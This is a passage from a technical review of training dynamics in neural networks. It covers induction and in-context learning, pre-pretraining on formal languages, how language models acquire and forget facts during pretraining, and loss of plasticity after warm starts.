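Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, cited the BERT result as a case of one development being a prerequisite for another, and asked whether induction is a prerequisite for more abstract in-context learning. They trained billion-parameter models on 41.7 billion tokens, following the Pythia recipe. In one model, they left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair that had already occurred in the passage, such as the second B in A B … A B. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens.

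By step 5,000, an ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, while the model trained without the repeated pairs reached only 13.3%. Excluding the same number of tokens at random left accuracy at 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from did not cause the drop.

Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 tasks that require producing an answer rather than copying one, such as giving "Cairo" for Egypt after examples of other countries and their capitals. The model with little copying averaged 19.5%, and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When those cases were excluded, the model with little copying scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The ability appeared at about the same time in both models, and function-vector heads still formed.

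The abrupt induction stage is therefore not a prerequisite for this ability, at least at this size. The ability may still depend partly on induction, because the intervention reduced copying without eliminating it. At the end of training, accuracy on random repetition was still about a third of the ordinary model's, and some weak induction heads remained. The higher score with the answers excluded may partly reflect the training setup. Among the tokens that still counted in training, copying the continuation of an earlier match was always wrong, so training discouraged copying, which helps when the right answer is never among the examples. The main comparison used one run of each kind, but a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

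### Formal languages before English

Other experiments add an early stage instead of suppressing one. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models on an artificial language with strict rules and no meaning, then on English web text. They call the first phase pre-pretraining.

They expected a language to help if it met two conditions. It should have hierarchical structure, as English does when one clause sits inside another, and it should be definable in C-RASP, a restricted programming language. Some transformer can recognise any language that C-RASP can define, and earlier work suggests that transformers tend to learn such languages in a way that extends to longer strings. Hu and colleagues compared four languages in models of 160 million parameters:

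| Language | Example | Hierarchical | In C-RASP | Effect on English loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck: one kind of bracket | ((())) | yes | yes | lowers it |
| k-Dyck: many kinds, properly nested | ([{}]) | yes | no | lowers it more |
| k-Shuffle Dyck: many kinds, may cross | ([{])} | yes | yes | lowers it most |
| ww: a string and its copy | 123123 | no | no | no benefit |

The best language met both conditions, but k-Dyck, which is outside C-RASP, beat 1-Dyck, which is inside it. That comparison is uneven because 1-Dyck had only two tokens, while the other languages had 128.

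A one-billion-parameter model trained only on English reached its final loss after 1.63 billion tokens. A model of the same size that first trained on about 30 million tokens of k-Shuffle Dyck, a formal language, reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. In smaller models, an equally long first phase of English helped less than k-Shuffle Dyck, and random strings did harm. Extra training on a good formal language also stopped helping beyond a certain amount, a kind of harm also studied in work on warm starts.

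The benefit does not come from low-order statistics alone. Hu and colleagues fitted unigram, bigram and trigram models to the k-Shuffle Dyck text and generated imitations from each. All three imitations worked less well than the original text as a first training phase, with the unigram version the worst and the trigram version the best of the three.

### Whether English still uses the same heads

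At the end of the formal phase, Hu and colleagues searched for the half of the attention heads that best preserved performance on k-Shuffle Dyck. They then trained the full model on English, fixed the other heads at their average output, and tested the model. The selected half did better on English text and on BLiMP than random halves or the rejected half.

This test applies a selection made at an early checkpoint to the later weights, which was not done for the bigram subnetworks. It shows that heads important to the formal language were still unusually important after training on English. Like other ablations, it can't distinguish retained heads from repurposed ones. A head that once matched brackets may do something similar for English clauses, or may have taken on an unrelated function because it was already well connected to the rest of the network. Repeating the test with the heads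 that learn ww could help check this. If those heads proved just as important for English, a head's importance would reflect its existing connections more than the usefulness of what it had learned.

Keeping only the selected heads worsened judgements about word forms more than judgements about syntax and meaning, as one would expect if the formal phase mainly taught structure. But the formal phase had also improved judgements about word forms, so some of its benefit to English must have come through other parts of the model.

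### Which layers carry the benefit

Later studies found similar gains with other kinds of data in the first phase. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used the output of simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or removing its duplicates. After 2.1 million tokens of this, a model needed 55% of the usual web text to reach the same loss. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used grids of cells that change according to a rule, with a new random rule for every sequence. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, the grids worked better than k-Dyck or no first phase, and the largest model kept its advantage through 98 billion tokens of text. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) used logical derivations and reached 80% accuracy on linguistic tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens.

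To find which layers carry over something useful from a first phase of training, Jiang and colleagues kept either the attention layers or the MLP layers from that phase and reset the rest to random values. They first tested two-layer transformers that had to find one item among 30 pairs. Without a first phase, accuracy was 11.3%. After a first phase of removing duplicates, it was 18.9% with all the layers kept and 88.9% with only the attention layers kept. The attention layers had learned something useful, but keeping the MLP layers trained alongside them prevented most of the gain.

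The parts of a model trained in the first phase can also depend on each other. After a first phase on a cellular automaton, a model that kept all its weights reached 91.0% on a form of addition. Keeping only the MLP layers' weights led to 70.5%, which is below the 76.4% of a model with no first phase.

For larger models trained on natural language, keeping the MLP layers worked better than keeping attention. On web text it even beat keeping everything, cutting the text required from 55% to 42%. For code without comments, keeping attention worked best. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the transfer in their models to attention and suggest that MLP layers help only when the artificial data resembles the data that follows. The two studies used different artificial data and models of different sizes, so it is unclear whether they disagree. Testing both kinds of data on the same model would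 help clarify this.

Jiang and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Most of the benefit disappeared, so the first phase does more than set the weights to a convenient scale. Keeping or resetting a layer shows where the useful information was when the second phase began, but not whether it was still there at the end.

### Whether the artificial phase has to come first

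Artificial data might work equally well later in training if it simply taught a useful skill. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) placed the same artificial data at different points in the training of a 135-million-parameter model. The data trained the model to track a stack, a list from which only the newest item can be removed. For example, adding A and B, removing one item and then adding C leaves A and C. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on questions that require several linked facts.

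The stack task helped most when models trained on it first. It helped less when it came after 25%, 50% or 75% of the language training, and on average it did not help when it came after the end. Models that began with the task stayed ahead of models without it at every checkpoint tested, through 2.7 billion tokens of text, although the two groups had about the same loss on ordinary text. Replacing the stack with a queue, from which one removes the oldest item, made the later results worse than with no first phase.

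The comparison between early and late is imperfect because the stack task, when it comes last, may damage what the model has learned about language just before the final test. In a separate experiment, a four-layer model trained on the stack task after language was less accurate on long chains of reasoning than a model that had never seen the task. Such damage is a less convincing explanation for the smaller gains when the task came a quarter of the way through, because most of the language training was still ahead. Those smaller gains are better explained by the early phase affecting what the model learns from language afterwards. Shinnick and colleagues did not trace the circuits involved, and Biderman and colleagues warn that a training recipe can succeed without explaining anything.

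### Added stages and natural ones

An artificial first phase is a poor substitute for a stage that arises by itself. Ordinary language models don't spend their first steps on brackets alone. The experimenters also chose data they expected to help and looked for the amount that helped most, and Jiang, Lee and their colleagues reset the embeddings before moving on to text. These experiments therefore show that training on English *can* build on structure from an earlier phase, but not that it ordinarily builds on its own n-gram or induction stages. The formal phase also wasn't necessary in the study by Hu and colleagues, since the model without it reached the same loss with more English.

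Suppressing a natural stage avoids this objection but changes the training objective. Strengthening a natural stage when it would normally occur is a compromise that leaves the objective unchanged. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes such an experiment on four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Adding synthetic text during the period when induction heads normally form made them form faster in all four. In the largest model, text based on the 14-million-parameter model worked better than text based on the largest model itself.

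That experiment measured the strength of the induction heads, so it does not show whether anything later depended on them. The same method could test this by continuing the training and recording when function-vector heads appear. If they appeared earlier along with the induction heads, that would support Yin and Steinhardt's speculation with evidence from a stage that the model goes through anyway. If the function-vector heads still appeared at the usual time, that would agree with the results of Şahin and colleagues.

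## Facts acquired and forgotten during pretraining

A circuit such as induction helps predict a large share of text, so training keeps reinforcing it. A single fact, such as who wrote a particular book, may come up only a few times in billions of tokens, and what the model learns in between can disturb the weights that store it. Training could therefore preserve the mechanism for recalling facts while losing many of the facts.

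Language models forget less severely in pretraining than when they learn one type of knowledge after another, because pretraining mixes many types together. An early view that they forget nearly everything fits the results of *Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023), in which ordinary language models learned the types in sequence. Performance on each type peaked while the model was learning it and then dropped sharply, and repetition did not help. Later work on mixed data found slower forgetting, which repeated exposure can outpace.

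### Invented facts in a real training run

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of each exposure to a fact. (This is a different team from Chang, Tu and Bergen, who studied GPT-2's learning curves.) They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented things, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars, so that no model could have seen the facts before. They then resumed the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and inserted the passages into the ordinary batches. Forty passages appeared once, 40 ten times in identical wording, and 40 ten times in new wording each time, with 100 training steps between exposures. Ordinary training then continued for another 1,500 steps.

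For each passage, the team wrote 15 sentences with the ending missing and recorded the log-probability the model assigned to the correct ending at every step. Five sentences came straight from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five required combining several of its statements.

The log-probability rose over the first few steps after each exposure and then began to fall. Sentences from the passage gained the most, and sentences that combined statements gained the least. The gains were larger in the 7B model than in the 1B model. They were no larger at later checkpoints, even when all three checkpoints were trained at the same learning rate. Long pretraining therefore had not made the model better at learning a new fact.

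To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated the share of the improvement that was left t steps after the last peak,

R(t) = (ℓ_t − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

where ℓ is the log-probability of the right ending. R is 1 at the peak and 0 when the log-probability is back where it was before the first exposure. Plotted against the logarithm of t, R fell in nearly a straight line:

R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

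The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, but only base 10 makes its constants consistent with its batch size. If the decay constant a is 0.21, the model loses 21% of the improvement between steps 10 and 100, and another 21% between steps 100 and 1,000. This is a power law, because if a log-probability falls in proportion to log t, the probability falls as a power of t.

Repeating a passage in identical wording produced larger immediate gains than rewording it, even when the model was tested on paraphrases. But those gains also tended to fade faster, and both methods ended up at about the same level. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why removing duplicates from training data improves models. The evidence for faster forgetting is mixed, however. In the 7B model at 500 billion tokens, the forgetting rate a was 0.25 for identical wording and 0.21 for new wording,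 measured on sentences from the passages. In the 1B model at the same stage, the order was reversed, at 0.24 and 0.26.

The 7B model forgot more slowly at its last checkpoint than at the two earlier ones, but only because the learning rate had fallen by then. With a constant learning rate, the difference disappeared.

### How often a fact has to return

The straight line can be extended to the point where nothing is left of the improvement. For the 7B model at 500 billion tokens, with new wording and sentences from the passages, the estimate is 10^11.37 tokens. That is about 234 billion tokens, or 56,000 steps of about 4.2 million tokens each. With a = 0.21, the curve is

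R(t) ≈ 0.21 · log₁₀(56,000 / t)

If a fact appears only once every 60,000 steps, the model loses everything it learned from one appearance before the next, so its knowledge of the fact never accumulates, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval between appearances at which knowledge of a fact can still accumulate.

At shorter intervals, something is left of the earlier gains when the next one arrives. Suppose that every exposure adds the same gain and that each gain fades separately along this curve. The first assumption is roughly what the experiment found, apart from a larger gain at the first exposure. The second is a simplification, because R describes ten exposures fading together. After many exposures, the totals are:

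| Steps between exposures | Left of the latest gain at the next exposure | Left of all earlier gains together |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 43% | 9.9 gains |
| 5,000 | 22% | 0.8 gains |
| 60,000 | 0% | 0 |

If each exposure adds 0.2 nats to the log-probability of a fact's correct ending, and the fact recurs every 500 steps, the total gain levels off at about 2 nats, which makes that ending about seven times as likely as before. If the fact recurs every 5,000 steps, the ending becomes only about 18% more likely. The total stops growing in both cases because the gain from each exposure vanishes within 56,000 steps. On these assumptions, a fact could recur often enough to keep a lasting gain and still never become likely enough for the model to state it.

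The threshold is uncertain because Chang and colleagues observed forgetting for about 1,500 steps and extrapolated the line to 56,000. If the line flattens beyond the measured range, a trace of even very rare facts could survive. They also expect the threshold to differ between facts, for example because some have many related facts in the training data.

Cutting the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 made the gain from each exposure larger but forgetting faster. The decay constant for the same case rose from 0.21 to 0.31, and the estimated point of complete loss fell from 234 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. A fact that appears once every 21 billion tokens would keep 22% of its gain with the large batch and none with the small one. Part of the difference arises because the small batch takes 16 times as many updates to cover the same amount of text. Measured in updates, the point of complete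 loss fell only from 56,000 to about 10,500. The small-batch runs also started with a reset optimiser, so batch size was not the only difference from the original runs.

### The plateau before the first facts

The OLMo models had already been trained on at least 170 billion tokens when the invented facts were introduced, and they presumably had working mechanisms for recall. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) examined how those mechanisms form. They trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people, usually 64,000 of them, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes. They tested the model's recall of each person with sentence patterns it had never seen for that person, so remembering exact wording was not enough.

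The model first learned how common each answer is, for example how many people were born in Shanghai. Its loss then plateaued at the best value possible without information about individuals. It learned which answer belonged to which person only after this plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

Earlier research had described how trained models recall facts. An early attention layer combines the tokens of a name at its last token. MLP layers then use the combined name to look up the facts they store about the person, and a late attention layer moves the requested attribute to the position just before the answer.

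To test whether the lack of this attention caused the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved checkpoints from one run and restarted training from the same initial weights. In the new run, they replaced the attention patterns with those of a saved checkpoint. With patterns from after the plateau, the plateau disappeared, and patterns from late in the plateau helped more than those from its beginning. The restarted model saw the same biographies as the original, so a lack of data about each person cannot fully explain the plateau. The researchers think that until the late attention layer connects answers to names, the training signal from a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant words and hardly reaches the MLP layers at the name.

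Attention patterns from the first 500 to 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained network. The model was then learning which answers are common for each attribute, so it attended mostly to the words that identify the attribute and little to the name. As with the unigram solution in the Markov chain tasks, the first stage moved attention away from where the next stage needed it.

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues made the i-th person's frequency proportional to 1/i^α, so that everyone is equally common when α is 0. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. Apparently, a few common people are enough for the model to form the recall circuit, which then works for everyone else. But the model learns the rarest people slowly.

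A better schedule trained the model on a small group of people first and on everyone afterwards. With 128,000 people, the model reached 94.9% accuracy. To check that the gain did not come simply from seeing fewer people, the researchers trained another model on a fixed 83,000. It scored 97.7% on those people, equivalent to 63.3% of all 128,000. Learning the later people therefore built on a circuit that formed while the model was training on the first group. The model retains hardly any facts from the biographies it reads during the plateau, but training on them does give it the means to learn and recall facts.

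### What new people do to old facts

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the finished model only on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones, and the damage was greater when there were more new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final damage but not the initial drop.

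Fine-tuning on people already in the model's training data did not cause such a collapse. In a model that had learned about half the attributes of the less common people, further training on them raised accuracy to nearly 70%. Unfamiliar people are harder to learn because the model predicts their attributes with too much confidence. This form of hallucination appears as soon as the model begins to learn real attributes. While fine-tuning corrects these errors, recall of old facts deteriorates.

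Fine-tuning hardly changed the attention patterns, although the researchers had first suspected that it disrupted them and left the stored facts intact. A small network with one hidden MLP layer and no attention, trained on 8,192 invented associations, also lost old associations rapidly when it learned new ones, so MLP layers alone can produce this kind of forgetting. The main damage therefore seems to be in the MLP layers, where the new facts interfere with the old. Putting the original MLP layers back into the fine-tuned transformer would test whether they account for the forgetting there too.

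When the training data covered several groups of people one after another, the model learned later groups more easily than earlier ones until the learning rate became too low, but it quickly forgot the earlier groups. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the easier learning to better attention patterns, which is good evidence that a model can keep its mechanism for recall after forgetting particular facts. However, many changes of group early in training, at a high learning rate, impaired later learning.

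### Facts that come and go in natural text

In ordinary pretraining, new facts usually appear mixed with familiar text, so forgetting should be less abrupt. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to a billion parameters on English Wikipedia. They labelled the people, places and other entities in the text, including indirect mentions such as "the team", which let them count how often a fact's subject and answer appeared together in each part of training.

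The 1B model was tested on factual questions every 20,000 steps. A fact counted as learned if the model answered correctly after failing at the previous checkpoint, and as forgotten if it failed after answering correctly at the previous checkpoint. The model kept learning and forgetting facts throughout training. It learned 8% of the facts that appeared in only 1 to 10 passages, and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than 1,000. Both learning and forgetting were more common among frequent facts.

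Gottesman and colleagues conclude that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns or forgets. That seems right, but it does not mean that frequent facts are easier to forget. A model knows more of the frequent facts, so it has more of them to forget. Scoring answers as right or wrong can also make a small change in probability count as learning or forgetting a fact. The study's batches contained only about 33,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of OLMo's, which would speed up forgetting if the results of Chang and colleagues apply here.

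The model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. This may be because a low learning rate protects recent gains, as it did at the last OLMo checkpoint. Wording seems to matter too. Among facts that appeared in more than ten passages, the ones the model got right were more often in passages that named both entities explicitly.

Facts that the model switched between getting right and wrong during training were also easier to override. Gottesman and colleagues put a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then asked the model to complete the same sentence. The more often an answer had flipped during training, the more likely the final model was to adopt the false one. The flips may therefore mark facts stored so weakly that small changes to the weights can make the answer right or wrong.

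### Which parts of the recall machinery change

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed the components that OLMo-7B uses for factual recall. They tested 40 checkpoints from the first 200,000 steps, plus the finished model, on ten kinds of fact, such as capitals and film directors. For each token, they traced which attention heads and feed-forward (MLP) layers contributed to the prediction. They called a component general if it contributed across the whole sentence. Other components contributed mainly to entity names, to answers of one kind, or to the answer of a single fact.

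The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads were fairly stable, while heads that served single answers changed most. The overlap between the answer-specific heads in the finished model and those at the previous checkpoint was only 0.2, which is the overlap between two sets of 99 heads that share 33. This is less striking given that the previous checkpoint was at step 200,000 and training ended at about step 652,000.

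Most feed-forward layers kept a general role. Some specialised in one kind of fact around steps 35,000 to 40,000, when accuracy passed 80%, but these usually became general again. Hakimi and colleagues warn that their method may exaggerate this stability. They set the activity threshold for assigning a role at 0.9 for feed-forward layers, compared with 0.1 for attention heads. They also treated each of the 32 layers as a single unit, but a layer contains thousands of neurons and can contribute to every sentence even if the neurons inside it change completely.

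These results can be reconciled with those of Zucchet and colleagues, who found stable attention patterns and damaged feed-forward memories, because the two studies measured different things. Zucchet and colleagues averaged attention over heads, so one head could replace another without changing the average. Hakimi and colleagues recorded whether a feed-forward layer was active, and an active layer can still have lost a fact. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) also reports that, in GPT-2 small, the proportions of different specialised heads levelled off late in continued pretraining, which could happen even if individual heads kept swapping roles.

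Together, the studies suggest that training keeps the general steps of recall but reassigns some heads and changes the stored facts. The Pythia circuits similarly kept their algorithm when individual heads changed roles. The evidence is strongest in the 44-million-parameter model, where the researchers observed both stable attention and the loss of facts in the same run.

### Whether a forgotten fact is erased

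A wrong answer does not establish that the fact has gone from the weights. One test, borrowed from the study of human memory, is to teach the fact again. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) describes the classical definition of savings as faster learning after apparent forgetting. One way to express it is

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn the fact) / (steps to learn a comparison fact)

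The measured savings from relearning depend heavily on the comparison, which varies between studies. Suppose a model needed 100 steps to learn a fact at first and needs 30 to relearn it. Savings are 70% compared with the first time. But if the same model now learns a new fact in 40 steps, because its recall machinery has improved, savings compared with the new fact are only 25%. Only that smaller figure is evidence of a hidden memory of the original fact. The choice of comparison matters in practice, since the model of Zucchet and colleagues learned later groups faster than earlier ones.

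*Lost but not erased* (2026) applies the test to speech models that had learned one language and then another. The researchers retrained each model on its first language and counted the steps it took to reach a set accuracy. To locate the source of the relearning advantage, they swapped layers with a comparison model, let the joined layers adjust briefly to each other, and timed relearning again. This method would suit factual recall well. But the sounds and patterns of a language recur constantly, so faster relearning of a language does not imply the same for single facts.

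The OLMo experiment came close to such a test. Repeated exposures did not produce larger gains than the first, but they came only 100 steps apart, when much of the earlier gain remained. A proper test would present the old fact alongside a new invented one only after the old fact's log-probability had returned to its starting point.

The probability a model assigns to its training statements can also provide evidence of hidden facts, without measuring relearning speed. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that learned a series of facts and afterwards failed every test question about some of them. When the training had repeated the same statement of each fact, these forgotten facts kept about 69% of the log-probability they had originally gained, although some of this could come from the familiar form of the statements. Many of the wrong answers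 named the most recently learned fact instead. Training on varied examples left only three facts for which the model failed every question, too few for a useful comparison.

A general preference for new answers could hide old facts without erasing them. Suppose the right answer to an old question has a logit of 5 and the answers used in the new facts have logits of 3. If fine-tuning adds 3 to the logits of all the new answers, they now exceed the old answer's logit by 6 to 5, although the old association is unchanged. If later training removes the preference, the old answer has the highest logit again without any further training on the old fact.

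*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a shift of this kind in a pretrained model. If the new subjects share a feature that predicts their answers, the shift keeps helping with the new facts, so training never removes it and the old facts stay hidden. The shared feature also makes the new facts quicker to learn. The paper also cites research from the 1980s and 1990s in which small networks recovered forgotten associations after training on unrelated ones.

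Zucchet and colleagues observed a similar recovery. At low learning rates, the model's performance on earlier people sometimes dropped and then partly improved again, even though the new biographies contained no information about them. The recovered facts must therefore have remained in the weights while performance was low. After many changes of group at low learning rates, however, the model no longer showed any knowledge of the earlier people. Training may have erased those facts or only made them inaccessible.

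## Warm starts and loss of plasticity

When Zucchet and colleagues switched their model between groups of people many times early in training, at a high learning rate, it became worse at learning later groups. The model had lost some of its plasticity, the ability to keep learning new data well, which is different from forgetting the earlier groups. Early training can therefore harm a later stage in a way that a search for old circuits would miss, because the early structure may leave the weights a poor starting point even if it no longer does anything recognisable.

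The simplest demonstration uses a warm start, in which training begins from weights already trained on other or earlier data.

### Half the data first

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, randomly split a set of labelled images in half. They trained a network on one half until it stopped improving, then continued training it on all the images. For comparison, they trained a randomly initialized network on all the images from the start. Because the split was random, the task was the same in both phases and only the number of images changed.

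They did this with an 18-layer ResNet, a three-layer MLP and logistic regression, which is a linear classifier. Accuracy on held-out images, in per cent, was as follows when they used the Adam optimiser:

| Network | CIFAR-10, fresh / warm | CIFAR-100, fresh / warm | SVHN, fresh / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 78.0 / 74.4 | 41.4 / 35.0 | 93.6 / 93.5 |
| MLP | 39.4 / 36.1 | 11.6 / 9.9 | 76.7 / 69.4 |
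| Logistic regression | 33.8 / 33.3 | 10.2 / 9.9 | 22.4 / 22.2 |

With plain gradient descent, the ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.2% from a fresh start and 51.7% from a warm one. The gap was larger when the first phase contained less data, and a few passes through the first half of the data were enough to cause it. When images were added 1,000 at a time and the ResNet trained to convergence after each addition, the gap kept growing.

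This harm didn't show in the training results, because the warm and fresh ResNets both reached the highest possible training accuracy. These ResNets have about 11 million weights and can fit the training images in many ways. Solutions that differ only on unseen images have the same training loss. Once a network classifies every training image correctly and with high confidence, its gradients are close to zero, so further training does little to move it towards a better solution. The harm is much smaller in logistic regression because its loss has no separate valleys where training could get stuck.

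Suppose most cats in the first half of the training images are on sofas. A network trained on that half first could learn to recognise sofas, then memorise each outdoor cat in the second half as an exception. A network trained on all the images from the start would be more likely to learn what cats look like. Both would label every training image correctly, but the first would do worse on new outdoor cats. Ash and Adams similarly suggest that the first phase of training may rule out the solutions that explain the data most naturally. They did not examine what features their networks had learned.

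They also tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some warm-started ResNets matched fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with the weights they started from. In those runs, later training seems to have removed the harm by overwriting most of what the networks learned in the first phase, which also removed the time savings. A low correlation between weights is only indirect evidence that the earlier functions were gone.

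### Shrinking the weights and adding noise

Ash and Adams found a remedy that keeps most of what the first phase taught. Before each new round of training, they changed every weight θ to

θ ← λθ + p

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 and p is a small amount of random noise. They called this shrink-and-perturb. In the experiment with 1,000 images at a time, a λ of 0.6 made the ResNet as accurate as one retrained from scratch, and it trained much faster.

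Their explanation is that shrinking restores a balance between old and new images. In a network with L layers, ReLU activations and no bias terms or normalisation, multiplying all the weights by λ (between 0 and 1) multiplies the logits by λ^L. The network's predicted class for every image stays the same, and only its confidence falls. With three layers and λ = 0.6, the logits shrink to 0.216 of their former size.

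Now suppose there are two classes. On an old image, the correct class leads by 4 logits, and on a new image it trails by 4. The gradient pushes up the correct logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class:

| | Push from the old image | Push from the new image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | 0.018 | 0.982 | 55 |
| After shrinking | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.4 |

Before shrinking, the new image almost entirely determines how the weights change, but afterwards both images influence the change, as they would in a fresh network. Ash and Adams measured the same kind of imbalance in a real ResNet and found that shrink-and-perturb reduced it.

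Gradient balance can't be the whole explanation, however. Shrinking only the last layer also makes the network less confident, but it did not remove the warm-start penalty, and neither did penalising confident predictions during training. Adding a lot of noise without shrinking can also balance the gradients, but it damaged what the network had learned, made training much slower and still left part of the gap. Some property of the weights throughout the network seems to matter. Shrinking largely preserves the network's answers, so the harm can be at least partly separated from what the network had learned.

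### Learning the new data and generalising from it

Loss of plasticity can mean a loss of trainability, where a network can no longer reduce its training loss on new data, or a loss of the ability to generalise, where it still fits the new training data but does worse on unseen examples. The warm-started ResNets had lost only the ability to generalise.

*Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2024) examined which loss occurs in modern networks, using four image datasets with a different architecture for each, including a small vision transformer. The networks trained first on between 10% and 100% of the images, with up to half of the labels replaced at random, and then on all the images with correct labels. Networks that had fewer images or more random labels in the first phase ended with lower test accuracy, but they still reached nearly perfect training accuracy.

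Lee and colleagues tried methods designed to maintain trainability under their harshest conditions, with only 10% of the images and half the labels random. These methods made the training loss fall faster but did not improve test accuracy. Penalising large weights and randomly altering the training images (data augmentation) helped more. The best results came from combining both with a version of shrink-and-perturb that moved the weights 80% of the way back to their initial values, though this did not quite close the gap to a fresh network. Ash and Adams did not use augmentation, so the accuracy lost to warm starting in their experiments may be larger than in ordinary practice.

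Lee and colleagues conclude that modern networks tend to keep trainability and lose generalisation after a warm start, but their experiments cover only one change of data. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) gave networks a long series of tasks in which every image received a new random label. Random labels leave nothing to generalise, so these tasks measure only trainability. A four-layer MLP fell from 100% training accuracy to chance after 50 tasks, and an 18-layer ResNet also lost trainability. Whether a modern network can still fit new data therefore depends on how often and how drastically the data have changed.

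### Two thousand tasks in a row

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence on long sequences of tasks. It turned ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, into a sequence of 2,000 tasks. In each task, a small convolutional network trained on 1,200 images to distinguish two classes and was tested on 200 others. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the level of a linear classifier. Accuracy often rose over the first few tasks before it declined, so earlier training helped until its harm outweighed the benefit.

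To look for causes, the team used a cheaper problem, handwritten digits whose pixels they shuffled in a new way for each of 800 tasks. The network saw each image once, so its accuracy depended mainly on how fast it learned. As accuracy declined, three properties of the network changed with it:

- Some units became inactive. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input passes back no gradient, so its incoming weights stop changing. At the highest learning rate shown, up to 25% of units were in this state after 800 tasks.
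- The weights grew, which can make training unstable.
- The effective rank of the hidden layers fell, meaning that their outputs varied along fewer independent directions. The formula is much like the one Xu used for the outputs of attention heads.

These changes accompany the loss of plasticity but may not cause it. The remedies the team tried help identify which changes matter. Penalising large weights kept them small and substantially reduced the loss of plasticity, although accuracy still declined. Dropout, which switches units off at random during training, stopped the fall in rank after about 200 tasks but made plasticity loss worse, so keeping the rank up is not enough to prevent it. Shrink-and-perturb limited all three changes, and accuracy hardly fell.

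The strongest evidence that inactive units contribute to loss of plasticity comes from continual backpropagation, a method that gives new random weights to a small share of the least useful units during training. It appeared to maintain plasticity indefinitely. But resetting a unit also gives it small weights and a new direction, so the result does not show that inactivity is the main cause.

A fourth proposal concerns the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move in a given direction. As Liu and Mou describe it, Lewandowski and colleagues argued in 2024 that long training removes curvature in many directions, which leaves fewer directions in which the network can learn the next task. In the earlier example, where the loss is a² + b², the curvature along b disappears if b stops affecting the loss, and gradients then no longer change b. An inactive unit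 is a special case, because small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the loss. Regularisers designed around this idea preserve some plasticity, but they also constrain the weights in other ways.

These explanations apply best to trainability. Lee and colleagues found that none of weight size, the share of active units or rank consistently tracked test accuracy after a warm start.

### Critical periods

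A brief early phase of training on misleading data can also do lasting damage to a network. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained image classifiers on blurred photographs before switching to sharp ones. The networks never became as accurate as those trained on sharp photographs from the start. The researchers compared this with critical periods in animals, when poor vision early in life causes a permanent deficit.

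Replacing photographs with white noise did much less harm than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the images. So the damage from blur can't come only from wasted training time. Achille and colleagues explain that blurred images convey some information, from which the network wrongly learns that images have no fine structure.

They also tracked the Fisher information of the weights, which measures how much the network's predictions change when the weights change slightly. It correlated strongly with how vulnerable the network was to blur at each point in training. Networks that started on blurred images ended up with higher Fisher information, which the researchers attribute to memorising labels case by case, as with the outdoor cats in the example above. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, made the critical period longer and less sharp, so the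 architecture alone doesn't determine its timing.

Refinetti and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on unblurred images also learn simple statistics first. This natural stage does no comparable damage. One likely reason is that the fine detail is in the data all along. A network that relies on average colours still makes errors that fine detail would correct, so its gradients keep pushing it to use that detail. A network trained on blurred images doesn't get those gradients until it has already settled on a solution that ignores fine detail.

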